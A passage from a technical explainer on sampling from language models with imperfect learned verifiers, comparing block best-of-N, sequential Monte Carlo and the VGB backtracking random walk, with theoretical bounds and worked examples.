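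### Why the highest score can be the wrong choice

Block best-of-N avoids low-scoring candidates more reliably, but it can discard the best outputs even when every score is exact. In the beam-search example of Rohatgi and colleagues, outputs are 20 bits long, and an opening 1 guarantees a reward of 1/512. An opening 0 has half that expected reward, but it earns the full reward of 1 if the last ten bits are all 0.

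With 32 candidates of five bits each, block best-of-N picks one that starts with 1 unless all 32 start with 0, which happens about once in four billion outputs. Starting with 1 gives a reward of 1/512, or about 0.002, and extra candidates make this outcome more certain. Block rejection sampling starts with a 0 about a third of the time. It then needs a block of five zeros in each of the last two rounds, and each pool contains one 64% of the time. Its average reward is about 0.14. One-bit blocks would raise that average to about 0.34, because a pool of 32 almost always contains the needed 0.

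Longer blocks improve block best-of-N in this case. After 12 bits, a candidate that starts with 0 and has zeros in positions 11 and 12 has a value of 1/256, twice that of any candidate starting with 1. A pool of 32 contains such a candidate 99% of the time. The last eight bits must then all be 0, and at least one of 32 candidates meets this condition only 12% of the time, so the average reward is about 0.12.

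The failure arises because the true value is the average reward over possible completions, and a rare excellent ending adds little to that average. If the score were the best reward that any completion could reach, keeping the top candidate at every step would find an optimal output. But the usual training on sampled completions does not directly estimate that maximum.

The example also works without tiny rewards. In a second version, which uses the exponential form of the target, an opening 1 earns a reward of 1/2. The target's average reward approaches 2/3 for long outputs, while beam search gets exactly 1/2 unless the number of prefixes it keeps is exponential in the output length.

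### Carrying many partial outputs

Sequential Monte Carlo addresses the fixed opening by carrying $N$ partial outputs, called particles, through the whole generation. Each round has three parts:

1. The base model extends every particle by one step, which may be a token or a block.
2. The sampler gives each particle a weight, equal to its new learned value divided by its learned value before the extension.
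3. The sampler draws $N$ particles from this set, with replacement and with probability proportional to weight. Particles with high weights may be copied several times, and those with low weights tend to disappear.

Block rejection sampling compares different continuations of one text, while sequential Monte Carlo compares texts with different beginnings, called particles. If one particle reaches a dead end, a copy of another replaces it. After the last round, the sampler returns one of the particles.

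Late scores therefore become useful. When the score arrives one token late, particles whose previous bit was 1 have $e$ times the weight of those whose previous bit was 0, so the share of 1s grows one round after the base model wrote them. In the task with groups of four bits, about half the particles fail in each group and drop out when the fourth bit reveals the failure. With 32 particles, the chance that all of them fail in a given group is tiny, even with single-bit steps.

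Copying reduces variety. In the three-letter task, about a third of the particles add a c at each step and are replaced by copies of the others. By a rough calculation, 32 particles would typically all descend from a single text about 40 letters back. The final 32 versions of a long output would then share one opening and differ only near the end, which makes them a poor substitute for 32 independent samples.

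### Bellman error and the cost of many particles

In October 2025, Rohatgi and colleagues described it as an open question whether these methods had guarantees comparable to those for backtracking. Four months later, Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, gave explicit bounds on the number of particles and the running time.

Their measure of verifier quality is the Bellman error, which is how far the verifier departs from the consistency condition of the previous section. Write $T$ for the number of steps, so that $T = H/L$ for blocks, and let $y_{1:t}$ be the first $t$ steps. The Bellman error is at most $\eta$ if, for every unfinished text,

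$$\frac{1}{1+\eta} \;\le\; \frac{\hat V(x, y_{1:t})}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\hat V(x, y_{1:t+1}) \,\big|\, y_{1:t}\big]} \;\le\; 1+\eta.$$

Zhu and Lu also assume that the learned value of a finished output equals its final reward. The learned value is then the true value if the Bellman error is zero. A positive error can compound over the remaining steps, making the learned value wrong by a factor of up to $(1+\eta)^T$. With $\eta = 1/T$, that factor stays below $e$ (about 2.72) at any length.

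The first positive result concerns a single particle whose steps are sampled exactly in proportion to base probability times learned value. This covers token-level guided sampling and block rejection sampling with unlimited candidates. The total variation distance from the target is at most $2T\eta$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $\eta$ is the Bellman error. For 100 steps, this bound is informative only if the Bellman error is below 0.5%, and it guarantees a distance of at most 0.1 only if the error is at most 0.05%. Grouping tokens into blocks reduces $T$, which allows a larger error per step.

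Zhu and Lu conclude that single-particle guidance improves meaningfully on the base model only when the Bellman error is of order $1/T$. But their theorem gives only an upper bound, so guidance may still help when the error is larger. In the three-letter task, the Bellman error is about 10% at nearly every position. For 100 letters, the bound is therefore about 20, while the actual distance is 0.35.

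The many-particle theorem needs a second condition: the learned value may not rise or fall by more than a factor of $R$ in one step. Sequential Monte Carlo then comes within a distance $\delta$ of the target if the number of particles satisfies

$$N \;\ge\; \frac{R^6\, T\, (1+\eta)^{6(T-1)}}{2\delta}.$$

If $\eta$ is of order $1/T$, the exponential factor stays bounded, and the total running time is of order $R^6T^2/\delta$. This is polynomial in the number of steps, but the particle counts are large. With $R = 2$, 50 steps, a Bellman error of 2% and a target distance of 0.1, the formula gives about 5.4 million particles, and even with exact values it gives 16,000.

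The condition on $R$ also excludes many of the tasks described so far. If wrong outputs earn a reward of 0, the score can drop from positive to zero in one step, which no finite $R$ allows. Longer blocks worsen the problem because a change by a factor of up to $R$ per token can become a factor of $R^L$ per block, which the formula then raises to the sixth power.

Zhu and Lu prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm that samples from the base model and looks up scores needs time of order at least $(1+\eta)^{2T/3}$ to come within a distance of 1/3. For a fixed $\eta$, this is exponential in the output length. The bound applies to the hardest verifiers with a given Bellman error, whose small inconsistencies can compound into enormous errors in value, so a verifier with a fixed Bellman error may still be useful. In the three-letter task, for example, the score is never more than 20% too high.

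### A correction for the finite pool

Zhu and Lu also show how to correct the bias from a finite number of candidates. Their method does several complete runs of what amounts to block rejection sampling. At each step of a run, it divides the chosen candidate's score by the pool's average score. The product of these ratios, $w$, measures how strongly the sampler favoured that output relative to the base model.

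The method then compares each new output $y'$ with the output $y$ that it currently holds. It switches to the new one with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{r(x,y')/w'}{r(x,y)/w}\right\}.$$

The more heavily the pools favoured an output, the higher the reward it needs to be accepted. This is a Metropolis–Hastings step, a standard way to turn a biased proposal into a random process that converges to the right distribution. It works here because the sampler has an exact record of which candidates it drew and how it chose among them, even though it cannot compute the overall probability of producing a given output.

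Under the same two conditions, and with a Bellman error of order $1/T$, the running time is of order $R\,T^3$, up to logarithmic factors. The number of complete outputs needed grows only with $\log(1/\delta)$, so high accuracy takes less computation than with sequential Monte Carlo. The guarantee holds except with a probability that the user can make small. However, it requires on the order of $T^2$ candidates per step, which is 2,500 for 50 steps, ignoring constants. Rohatgi and colleagues used at most 32 in their experiments. The theoretical result is the closest to a guarantee for block rejection sampling, and it depends on both the large candidate pools and the added correction.

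### Guarantees when errors are small on average

Zhu and Lu require the verifier to be nearly consistent on every possible text. Golowich and colleagues replace this with an average. Let $\pi^*_t$ be the distribution over texts of $t$ steps proportional to base probability times true value, and let $\hat\pi_t$ be the same with the learned value. The chi-squared divergence between them is

$$\chi^2_t \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*_t}\left[\frac{\pi^*_t(y)}{\hat\pi_t(y)}\right] - 1.$$

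It is large when the verifier undervalues texts that matter under the target. If the final reward is exact, sequential Monte Carlo with $N$ particles satisfies

$$D_{\text{TV}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{act}}}{N}}\left(T + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\sqrt{\chi^2_t}\right).$$

The coefficient $C_{\text{act}}$ limits how much the true value can rise in one step but not how far it can fall, so the bound does not get worse as the rewards of wrong outputs approach 0. (The formal statement assumes rewards above 0.)

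Overvaluing text that cannot succeed has a limited effect on this measure. In the task with groups of four bits, a verifier that misses a failure until the fourth bit overvalues some texts by an infinite factor. But at the decisive bit it only spreads probability over twice as many texts as it should, so $\chi^2_t$ is 1 at that bit and 0 elsewhere.

In the three-letter task with the 20% error and an exact final reward, $\chi^2_t$ is only about 0.008. For 100 letters, the bound guarantees a distance of 0.1 with about 1.8 million particles. Token-level guided sampling stays at a distance of about 0.35 however much computation it uses, so the particles do correct the verifier's errors, but it takes a great many of them. The same formula applied to blocks of five letters gives about 360,000 particles, because the drop in the number of steps outweighs the rise in the coverage coefficient. With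 blocks longer than about five letters, the rise in the coverage coefficient outweighs the drop in steps, and the required number of particles grows again.

A few very bad scores can make the chi-squared divergence infinite. For this case, Golowich and colleagues prove a variant that excludes texts that the verifier undervalues by more than a chosen factor. The target probability of those texts, summed over the steps, is added to the error, and more particles cannot reduce this term.

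Sequential Monte Carlo also has a weakness that better scores do not fix. Even with the true value and a coverage coefficient of 2, the number of particles it needs to come close to the target grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$, while token-level guided sampling needs only one. This is because sequential Monte Carlo extends each particle without guidance and then resamples from the set, so whether a good particle survives depends on which others happen to be in the set.

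Golowich and colleagues remove this interference by building each new set one particle at a time. Their modified sampler picks a random particle from the previous set, extends it with the base model, and accepts the result with probability proportional to the new score divided by the old one. It repeats this until it has accepted $N$ particles. The distance from the target is then at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{\chi^2_t},$$

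which is zero for a perfect verifier, even with one particle. In the three-letter task with 100 letters, about 8,200 particles now guarantee a distance of 0.1, instead of 1.8 million. The sampler has to know a limit on how much the learned value can rise in one step, since it uses that limit to set its acceptance probabilities.

If the learned value is within a fixed factor of the true value for every text, a further change reduces the computation needed for high accuracy. The sampler runs ordinary sequential Monte Carlo, then accepts or discards the whole run based on the average weights recorded during it. The number of particles needed grows in proportion to $T$, up to a logarithmic factor, and only logarithmically as the permitted distance shrinks. The particles can run in parallel, so with enough hardware one run takes a number of rounds proportional to $T$.

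Some growth with length is unavoidable for this family of methods. Golowich and colleagues consider any sampler that keeps a set of partial outputs, or particles, and chooses each set without using scores from later steps. If the learned value can be wrong by a factor of up to $e^3$ (about 20), no such sampler with at most $\log T/(4\log\log T)$ particles can guarantee a close match to the target for all long outputs. Block rejection sampling seems to fit this description if each block counts as a step, since it keeps one partial output between rounds.

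The limit is mainly of theoretical interest, because the formula gives more than two particles only for outputs longer than about 200 billion steps. When the verifier has errors of this size, known methods need a number of particles at least proportional to $T$, and nobody has yet shown how far a better algorithm could reduce that number.

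## Theory: backtracking at random corrects the verifier's errors

The samplers in the previous section handle an imperfect verifier by keeping many partial outputs at once. VGB keeps only one, but it can erase the last token and try again. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if a sampler erases at random, with the right probabilities, the verifier's errors no longer build up as the output gets longer, although the sampler needs a large number of steps.

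In the backtracking method of Botta and colleagues, the user chooses how many tokens to erase and how often to retry. VGB has no such settings because the learned value determines the chance of erasing.

### A walk on the tree of unfinished outputs

All possible texts form a tree. The root is the empty output, each text branches into the texts that are one token longer, and the leaves are the finished outputs of $H$ tokens. Token-level guided sampling starts at the root and only moves down, while VGB can also move up by one token.

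At each step, VGB stays where it is with probability 1/2. Otherwise it moves, and it chooses the move with these probabilities:

$$\Pr(\text{erase}) = \frac{\hat V(x, y_{1:h})}{\hat V(x, y_{1:h}) + S}, \qquad \Pr(\text{add } a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x, y_{1:h})\,\hat V(x, y_{1:h}, a)}{\hat V(x, y_{1:h}) + S}.$$

Here $S$ is the average score of the one-token extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities. At the root the walk can only add a token, and at a finished output it can only erase one.

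If the current text scores 0.3, the walk erases in 75% of its moves when the possible extensions average 0.1, and in 25% when they average 0.9. When it extends the text, it chooses among next tokens with the same relative probabilities as token-level guided sampling. Rohatgi and colleagues describe VGB as a one-line change to that method.

The walk randomly stays put on some steps so that it doesn't strictly alternate between odd and even text lengths. Every move changes the length by one, so a walk that always moved could never be at a finished output of even length after an odd number of steps.

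### Why errors in intermediate scores cancel

To see where the walk spends its time, give a weight to the link between each text and the text one token shorter:

$$w(y_{1:h}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{1:h} \mid x)\cdot \hat V(x, y_{1:h}).$$

Multiplying the numerator and denominator of both move probabilities by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{1:h} \mid x)$ turns them into ratios of these weights. So at every text, the walk follows each available link with probability proportional to the link's weight.

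For a walk of this kind, the long-run share of time spent at a text is proportional to the total weight of its links. Suppose a link of weight $w$ joins texts $u$ and $v$, and let $Z$ be the sum of the totals over all texts. With these shares, the walk is at $u$ with probability (total at $u$)/$Z$, and it then crosses to $v$ with probability $w/(2 \times \text{total at } u)$. The product is $w/(2Z)$, which is also the probability of being at $v$ and crossing to $u$. Since the two crossings are equally likely for every link, the shares stay constant, and they are called the stationary distribution.

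A finished output has only one link, the one to the text without its last token. Its share of time is therefore proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{1:H} \mid x)\cdot \hat V(x, y_{1:H}).$$

If the verifier uses the exact final reward for finished outputs, the long-run share of time the walk spends at each one is proportional to the base model's probability times the final reward, which is the target distribution. The scores of unfinished texts affect how long the walk spends at those texts and how quickly it converges, but not the relative shares of the finished outputs. An inflated score makes the walk enter a branch too often, but it also makes the walk leave that branch more often, and the two effects cancel.

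The idea comes from theoretical computer science. As Rohatgi and colleagues recount, Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum introduced such a walk in *Approximate Counting, Uniform Generation and Rapidly Mixing Markov Chains* (1989). They studied problems such as choosing at random among all the true/false assignments to a logical formula's variables that satisfy the formula. With exact counts, an algorithm can set the variables one at a time, choosing each value in proportion to the number of satisfying assignments that remain possible with it. A 1986 method did this with approximate counts, but it amplified their errors. The Sinclair–Jerrum walk avoids this by sometimes unsetting a variable.

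The 1989 Sinclair–Jerrum walk is a special case of VGB in which the base model makes every string equally likely and the final reward is 0 or 1. VGB itself allows any base model and any non-negative final reward. In the special case, the true value of a prefix is the number of its correct completions divided by the total number of completions, which is known. The three-letter task has a uniform base model and a 0/1 reward, so the Sinclair–Jerrum walk already covers it.

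### A worked example with two letters

The three-letter task, where an output is correct if it contains no `c`, is small enough to solve by hand when $H$ is 2. After one letter, the true value of `a` and of `b` is 2/3. Suppose the verifier scores `a` at 4/3, twice its true value, and scores everything else correctly. A true value cannot exceed 1, because it is an average of rewards between 0 and 1, but VGB only needs nonnegative scores. These figures are calculated from the definition of VGB and do not come from Rohatgi and colleagues.

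The link to `a` has weight 1/3 × 4/3 = 4/9, and the link to `b` has weight 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. Each correct two-letter output has base probability 1/9 and reward 1, so its link has weight 1/9. Texts that contain a `c` have weight 0, so the walk never visits them. The table shows all the weights multiplied by 9.

| Text | Learned value | Weight of the link to the shorter text | Total weight of all its links | Long-run share of time |
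|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | not needed | none | 6 | 30% |
| `a` | 4/3 | 4 | 6 | 30% |
| `b` | 2/3 | 2 | 4 | 20% |
| `aa`, `ab`, `ba`, `bb` (each) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% |

Token-level guided sampling chooses the first letter in the ratio 4 to 2, so two thirds of its outputs start with `a`, compared with half in the target distribution.

The walk also moves from the empty text to `a` two thirds of the time. But from `a`, four of the six units of weight lead back to the empty text, so the walk erases in 2/3 of its moves from there, compared with only 1/2 from `b`. In the long run, it spends 5% of its time at each of the four correct outputs. If we check the text at a random late moment and keep it only if it is finished, the output we get starts with `a` exactly half the time.

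Erasing also lets VGB use a score that arrives one token late. In the earlier example with random bits, where each 1 raises the reward, token-level guided sampling could not use the delayed score to choose a bit. VGB also chooses each bit without help from the score, but it erases in 65% of its moves after a 0 and in only 41% after a 1, so it tends to keep the 1s.

The effect is stronger in the task with groups of four bits. If the third bit is wrong, the base model can only write a fourth bit that scores 0, so the walk has to backtrack. Rohatgi and colleagues note that their theorems do not strictly cover this case, because the score of a text that can no longer be completed correctly is too high by an infinite factor, but they expect that a guarantee can be proved.

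### What happens if the walk stops at the first finished output

In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stop the walk at the first finished output it reaches instead of running it for a fixed time. This saves steps but loses the exact guarantee. They acknowledge that stopping early can bias the outputs, and they leave the size of the bias as an open question.

In the two-letter example, the bias is easy to calculate:

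1. From the empty text, the walk goes to `a` with probability 2/3 and then finishes with probability 1/3. A round therefore ends with an output that starts with `a` with probability 2/9.
2. It goes to `b` with probability 1/3 and then finishes with probability 1/2. A round therefore ends with an output that starts with `b` with probability 1/6.
3. In all other cases, the walk returns to the empty text and starts a new round.

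The share of outputs that start with `a` is therefore (2/9)/(2/9 + 1/6) = 4/7, or about 57%. This lies between the 67% of token-level guided sampling and the correct 50%. Running the walk for a long time first, and then stopping at the next finished output, would still give a share of about 54%.

A mistaken score for the first letter can cause much less bias in longer outputs, because the walk revisits that letter many times before it finishes. If the verifier doubles the score of `a` only at the first of ten letters, about 51% of the outputs from the stopped walk start with `a`.

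Suppose the verifier overvalues every unfinished text ending in `a` by 20%, as in the earlier version of the task, and the final reward is exact. At 100 letters, the stopped walk starts with `a` about 50.05% of the time, compared with 54.5% for token-level guided sampling. Most of the remaining bias is near the end, where the walk has had little chance to backtrack, and the second-to-last letter is `a` in about 52% of outputs. By this calculation, the total variation distance from the target stays below 0.04 at any length, while for token-level guided sampling it is 0.35 at 100 letters and keeps growing. The task is unusually regular, so we cannot conclude from these figures that stopping early is harmless in general.

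### The guarantee

The long-run shares are only useful if the walk approaches them in a reasonable time. The main theorem of Rohatgi and colleagues gives a limit on that time under two assumptions. The learned value of every unfinished text must be within a factor of $\kappa = 1+\varepsilon$ of its true value, in either direction, and the final reward must be exact. Then, for any permitted error $\delta$, it is enough to run VGB for

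$$T = \tilde O\big(H^2 \cdot \kappa^4 \cdot \log(1/\delta)\big)$$

steps, where the tilde means that the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. At that point, the walk is at a finished output with probability at least $1/(8\kappa H)$. When it is, the distribution of that output is within a total variation distance of $\delta$ from the target.

The permitted error $\delta$ does not depend on the verifier's accuracy. Even if the verifier is always off by 20%, a user can make $\delta$ as small as desired by running the walk for longer. With a worse verifier, VGB needs more time to reach the same accuracy. The factor $\kappa^4$ is about 2 for a 20% error, 16 if scores can be off by a factor of 2, and 10,000 if they can be off by a factor of 10.

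For the exponential form of the target, the regret is at most $\beta\delta$, which again does not grow with length. If the final scores are also inexact, the walk converges to the distribution those scores define, and running it longer cannot correct their errors.

The walk is unlikely to end on a finished output, which adds to the running time. With a perfect verifier, the links at every level of the tree have the same total weight, so the walk spends only $1/(2H)$ of its time at finished outputs, or $1/200$ for 100 tokens. If the text is unfinished after $T$ steps, the user has to run the algorithm again. The expected number of runs grows in proportion to $H$, which brings the total to order $H^3$ steps per output.

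The theorem shows how the number of steps grows, but its constants are too large for planning. For 17 tokens, a 20% error and a permitted distance of 0.1, the constants in the proof give roughly 370,000 steps for a single run. The walk in the bracket experiment, which stopped at its first finished output, took about 393 steps.

### Why no branch can trap the walk for long

A walk is slow to reach its long-run distribution if the tree contains a region that it rarely leaves. The proof rules this out using a quantity called conductance. A region's conductance is the probability that the next step leaves the region, given that the walk has reached its long-run distribution and is currently inside. The conductance of the whole walk is the lowest conductance of any region where the walk spends at most half its time in the long run.

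If a region consists of a text $v$ and some of its continuations, the walk can always leave it by erasing the last token of $v$. That exit has weight $\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)\hat V(v)$, which is at least $1/\kappa$ times the weight it would have with true values.

The next step is to limit the time the walk spends inside. With true values, the links at each depth below $v$ have a total weight of exactly $\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)V^*(v)$, because a text's true value is the average of the true values one token later. With learned values, the total at each depth is at most $\kappa$ times larger. There are at most $H$ depths, and each link counts towards the two texts it joins. The walk also stays put half the time, so the chance of leaving at the next step is at least

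$$\frac{1}{4\kappa^2 H}.$$

Any region that does not contain the root is made up of such pieces, and at least one piece is no easier to leave than the whole region. If a region contains the root, the same argument applies to the rest of the tree.

In this calculation, the walk's errors at different depths add up, so the total is at most $\kappa H$ times its starting value. Token-level guided sampling multiplies the output's probability by another error factor at every choice, so its errors can compound to a factor of $\kappa^H$.

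In the two-letter example, the hardest region to leave is `b`, `ba` and `bb`. The walk leaves it with probability 1/6 per step, while the general bound guarantees only 1/32. A standard theorem limits the settling time to one over the square of the conductance, up to logarithmic factors. Squaring $4\kappa^2 H$ gives the $H^2$ and the $\kappa^4$ in the guarantee.

### What erasing costs

Part of the quadratic running time would remain even with a perfect verifier. The average score of a text's extensions would then equal the score of the text itself, so the walk would be equally likely to erase a token or add one. The text's length would drift at random, and starting from the empty text, the walk would need exactly $H^2$ moves on average, not counting pauses, to reach its first finished output of $H$ tokens. That is 10,000 moves for 100 tokens, while token-level guided sampling would need 100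 and would be exact. VGB is therefore a poor choice when the verifier is known to be nearly perfect.

Rohatgi and colleagues note that the sampler can avoid the repeated runs by giving each finished output an extra link to itself, with a weight proportional to the output's existing weight. The walk then spends more time at finished outputs. In the two-letter example, an extra weight of 3 for each correct output raises their combined share of time from 20% to 50%. All four outputs gain by the same factor, so their relative shares stay correct. This change, which the researchers credit to *Liftings of Tree-Structured Markov Chains* by Thomas Hayes and Alistair Sinclair (2010), reduces the total computation from order $H^3$ to order $H^2$.

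They suggest that $H^2$ may be a fundamental barrier for algorithms like VGB, but they do not prove it, and they list finding faster algorithms as an open problem. The modified sequential Monte Carlo method of Golowich and colleagues also needs total work of about $H^2$ when scores are within a fixed factor of the truth, but it can take less elapsed time because its particles can run in parallel, while a single walk must make its moves one after another.

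When the vocabulary is too large to score every token, the theoretical version of VGB uses rejection sampling. It proposes either an erasure or one token drawn from the base model, each with probability 1/2, and accepts the proposal with probability proportional to its score. The number of proposals needed per move is roughly proportional to the per-step coverage coefficient $C_{\text{act}}$. Setting the acceptance probabilities requires approximate values for both $C_{\text{act}}$ and $\kappa$, and users will rarely know either.

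The experiments approximate this. At each move, the program draws 32 candidate tokens, then either adds one of them or erases, choosing among these 33 options in proportion to their weights. Each candidate's weight is its score, and the weight of erasing is 32 times the current text's score. For example, if the current text scores 0.2, erasing has weight 6.4. If the 32 candidates' scores add up to 9.6, the program erases with probability 0.4. The approximation approaches the correct probabilities as the number of candidates grows, but the theorem does not cover it with only 32.

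A step can also be a block of tokens, which combines erasing with the parallel blocks of the previous section. For 100 letters of the three-letter task, blocks of five shorten the walk from 100 levels to 20, which reduces the number of sequential moves from about 10,000 to about 400. Each move needs more proposals, because the coverage coefficient rises from 1.5 to about 7.6. By this rough estimate, which ignores constants, the total number of letters drawn is about 15,000 with or without blocks.

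Momentum is another way to reduce the random drift. Hayes and Sinclair modified the 1989 walk so that it tends to keep going in the same direction. Their version has two copies of every text, one for moving down and one for moving up, and cancels opposite movements where they balance. The long-run shares stay the same. According to Rohatgi and colleagues, this reduces the number of steps to about $\varepsilon H^2$ when the errors are small. That is roughly $H$ steps if the error $\varepsilon$ is about $1/H$, but still quadratic in $H$ for a fixed error.

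Rohatgi and colleagues also tried adding momentum to VGB. It saved many steps but lost some of the improvement in the output distribution, and they suspect a fundamental trade-off between speed and accuracy. Part of the reason may be that the walk stops early, at its first finished output. A walk that seldom turns back reaches that output in much the same way as token-level guided sampling, so it has less opportunity to correct the verifier's bias.

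### The fastest way to reach one good output

VGB aims for the right distribution over outputs, but sometimes a user needs only one correct answer. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) works out the best way to backtrack in that case, for a general model of text generation. The program keeps all the partial outputs it has seen. At each step it picks one of them, and the language model draws a random continuation. The best strategy reaches a target, such as a correct answer, with the fewest draws on average.

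$\text{OPT}(y)$ is the expected number of draws that the best possible strategy needs from text $y$. The optimal algorithm keeps one text at a time. It draws a continuation of that text and switches to it if its $\text{OPT}$ is lower. Otherwise, it discards the continuation and draws again from the same text. The texts it generates form a caterpillar tree, which is a central path with each discarded continuation attached directly to it.

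A collection of partial outputs is only as useful as its best member. If a new draw is better than everything seen so far, the program should continue from it. Otherwise, the previous best is still the best. An algorithm with exact access to $\text{OPT}$ therefore never has to go back more than one draw.

Going back even that far can save an exponential amount of work. Their example works like the earlier task in which only the all-zeros string is correct. Redrawing a single wrong step takes far less work than starting the whole output again.

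Azarmehr and colleagues show that VGB fits their model as a strategy that continues either from the current text or from the text one token shorter. Their optimal algorithm reaches the target faster but does not preserve the base model's distribution. In the earlier task with three random bits, the optimal algorithm makes the same choices as a sampler that uses the yes/no verifier, so it averages only 3.25 draws per output but writes `110` too often.

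The theorem assumes that the program is given the exact value of $\text{OPT}$, which nobody knows for a language model. Azarmehr and colleagues give a method for computing it, but the running time depends on the number of possible texts, which grows exponentially with their length.

The analysis also covers noisy estimates. If every request for a score returns the correct $\text{OPT}$ plus fresh random noise, the program can request the score repeatedly and average the results. When the noise is proportional to $\text{OPT}$, the total work is at most about the cube of the optimal number of draws. But a trained verifier usually returns the same score every time for the same text, so averaging would not remove its errors.

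Their practical version therefore differs from the caterpillar. It keeps every text produced so far and picks one at random, strongly favoring those the language model rates as promising, so it can return to any earlier point. On 100 arithmetic puzzles (combining four numbers to make 24), it solved 81% with GPT-4, compared with 74% for Tree of Thoughts, a method that expands several partial solutions level by level. It also used about 20% fewer tokens. The new method had two runs per puzzle, and a success in either counted. On 20 small crosswords, it solved three (15%), compared with one (5%) for a shortened version of Tree of Thoughts. These results support flexible backtracking as a practical method, but they do not test the optimality theorem.

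Azarmehr and colleagues also prove that if an adversary can shift each $\text{OPT}$ score by a fixed percentage, every algorithm needs a number of draws exponential in $\text{OPT}$ on some tasks. Their example is a large tree with one correct leaf, where false scores near the root make the wrong branches look as good as the right one.

This does not contradict VGB's guarantee, which also allows a fixed percentage error, because the two scores measure different things. One estimates the number of remaining draws, and a 10% error in an estimate of 1,000 allows for 100 draws' worth of wrong turns. VGB's verifier estimates the chance of success. In a comparable text-generation task with one correct output, that chance is 0 for every text off the correct path. A learned estimate within any fixed factor of the truth must also be 0 for those texts, so it would reveal the right branch at every step.

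## Theory: verifier errors that backtracking cannot repair

VGB's main guarantee assumes that the learned value of every unfinished text is within a fixed factor of its true value. Ordinary training cannot ensure this. In the bracket task of Rohatgi and colleagues, each position holds one of four brackets, so the next eight brackets after the opening can be chosen in 65,536 ways. The 10,000 training completions contain at most 10,000 of these, so the network has to extrapolate to the rest.

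Training also minimises squared error, which can be tiny even when the ratio of the estimated value to the true value is far from 1. If a prefix has a true value of 0.001 and the network estimates 0.01, the squared error is less than 0.0001, but the estimate is ten times too high.

### A condition on averages

Rohatgi and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem under a weaker condition. For every length $h$, including the full length $H$, it requires

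$$\mathbb{E}_{y_{1:h} \sim \pi^{*}}\left[\frac{\hat V(x, y_{1:h})}{V^{*}(x, y_{1:h})}\right] \le \kappa \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{y_{1:h} \sim \pi^{*}}\left[\frac{V^{*}(x, y_{1:h})}{\hat V(x, y_{1:h})}\right] \le \kappa.$$

Both averages are taken over the openings of outputs drawn from the target distribution. The first limits how much the verifier overvalues these openings, and the second how much it undervalues them. In the three-letter task, where the verifier overvalues texts ending in *a* by 20%, the averages are 1.10 and 0.92, so $\kappa$ is 1.1 instead of 1.2.

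An average can stay low despite large errors on rare texts. If a text has a target probability of 0.1%, overvaluing it by a factor of 100 adds only about 0.1 to the first average. But if the verifier gives a score of 0 to even one text that the target can produce, however rarely, the second average is infinite.

The first average has a simpler form. A prefix's target probability is its base probability times $V^{*}(x, y_{1:h})/V^{*}(x)$, where $V^{*}(x)$ is the true value of the bare prompt. The prefix's true value therefore cancels:

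$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}\left[\frac{\hat V(x, y_{1:h})}{V^{*}(x, y_{1:h})}\right] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\hat V(x, y_{1:h})\big]}{V^{*}(x)}.$$

A developer can estimate the right-hand side from ordinary samples. In the bracket task, the average score at each length should be close to the base model's success rate of 0.028. The right-hand side also includes any score the verifier gives to texts with no chance of success, which the left-hand side leaves out. Checking the right-hand side is safer because the walk can spend most of its time on such texts if they have high scores.

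The second average is harder to estimate because it depends on the openings of successful outputs, and the base model seldom produces successful outputs on a hard task.

### Coverage instead of the right distribution

Under this condition, Rohatgi and colleagues run VGB for

$$T = \tilde O\big(H^5 \cdot \kappa^6 \cdot \delta^{-4}\big)$$

steps and return the text that the walk held at a random moment. The resulting distribution $\hat\pi$ satisfies

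$$\Pr_{y \sim \pi^{*}}\left[\frac{\pi^{*}(y)}{\hat\pi(y)} > \frac{48H\kappa^2}{\delta}\right] \le \delta.$$

Every output keeps at least a fraction $\delta/(48H\kappa^2)$ of its target probability, except for a set of outputs with total target probability at most $\delta$. For $H = 100$ tokens, $\kappa = 1.2$ and $\delta = 0.1$, that fraction is about 1/69,000. Part of the loss comes from the time the walk spends at unfinished texts.

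This property, called coverage, is much weaker than a small total variation distance. Two outputs equally likely under the target could still differ in frequency by a factor of thousands. However, the loss grows only in proportion to length. In the three-letter task with 10,000 letters, token-level guided sampling produces a string with equal numbers of a's and b's about $10^{18}$ times less often than it should. The theorem limits this factor to about 6 million for VGB, except on outputs that together hold at most 10% of the target probability.

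The proof of the first theorem no longer works because the walk may now have bottlenecks. Suppose 0.1% of the target probability belongs to outputs that begin with a certain text, and the verifier undervalues that text by a factor of 1,000. This raises the second average only to about 2. But the link to the text has a thousandth of its proper weight, so the walk rarely enters that branch and, once inside, rarely leaves. If the final reward is exact, the long-run shares of the finished outputs are still correct, but the walk may take far too long to approach them.

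Rohatgi and colleagues instead use a recent tool called local stationarity. At a random moment in a long run, the probability flowing one way across a typical link nearly equals the probability flowing back, even if the walk has not converged. This is enough to show that the walk reaches most of the target's outputs reasonably often.

The step count is also much higher. For the 100-token example, the formula gives about $3 \times 10^{14}$ steps before constants and logarithmic factors, compared with about 50,000 for the first theorem. Rohatgi and colleagues did not try to find the best power of $H$.

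Sequential Monte Carlo has a stronger guarantee than VGB under nearly the same condition. With the right-hand form of the first average, the product of the two averages is exactly $1 + \chi^2_h$, where $\chi^2_h$ is the chi-squared divergence in the bounds of Golowich and colleagues. The condition therefore keeps that divergence below $\kappa^2 - 1$. For 100 tokens and $\kappa = 1.1$, their modified sampler comes within a distance of 0.1 of the target with about 210,000 particles. The sampler needs an exact final reward and a known limit on how much the score can rise in one step. So the verifier's errors do not force the weaker guarantee for VGB, which comes from the algorithm or its analysis.

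### From coverage to reward

Coverage is enough for someone who wants one good output and can check finished outputs. The method is to run VGB $N$ times and keep the output with the highest final reward. Write $F = 48H\kappa^2/\delta$ for the largest loss that the theorem allows outside the excluded set. If the final reward is 0 or 1, then

$$N = F \log(1/\eta)$$

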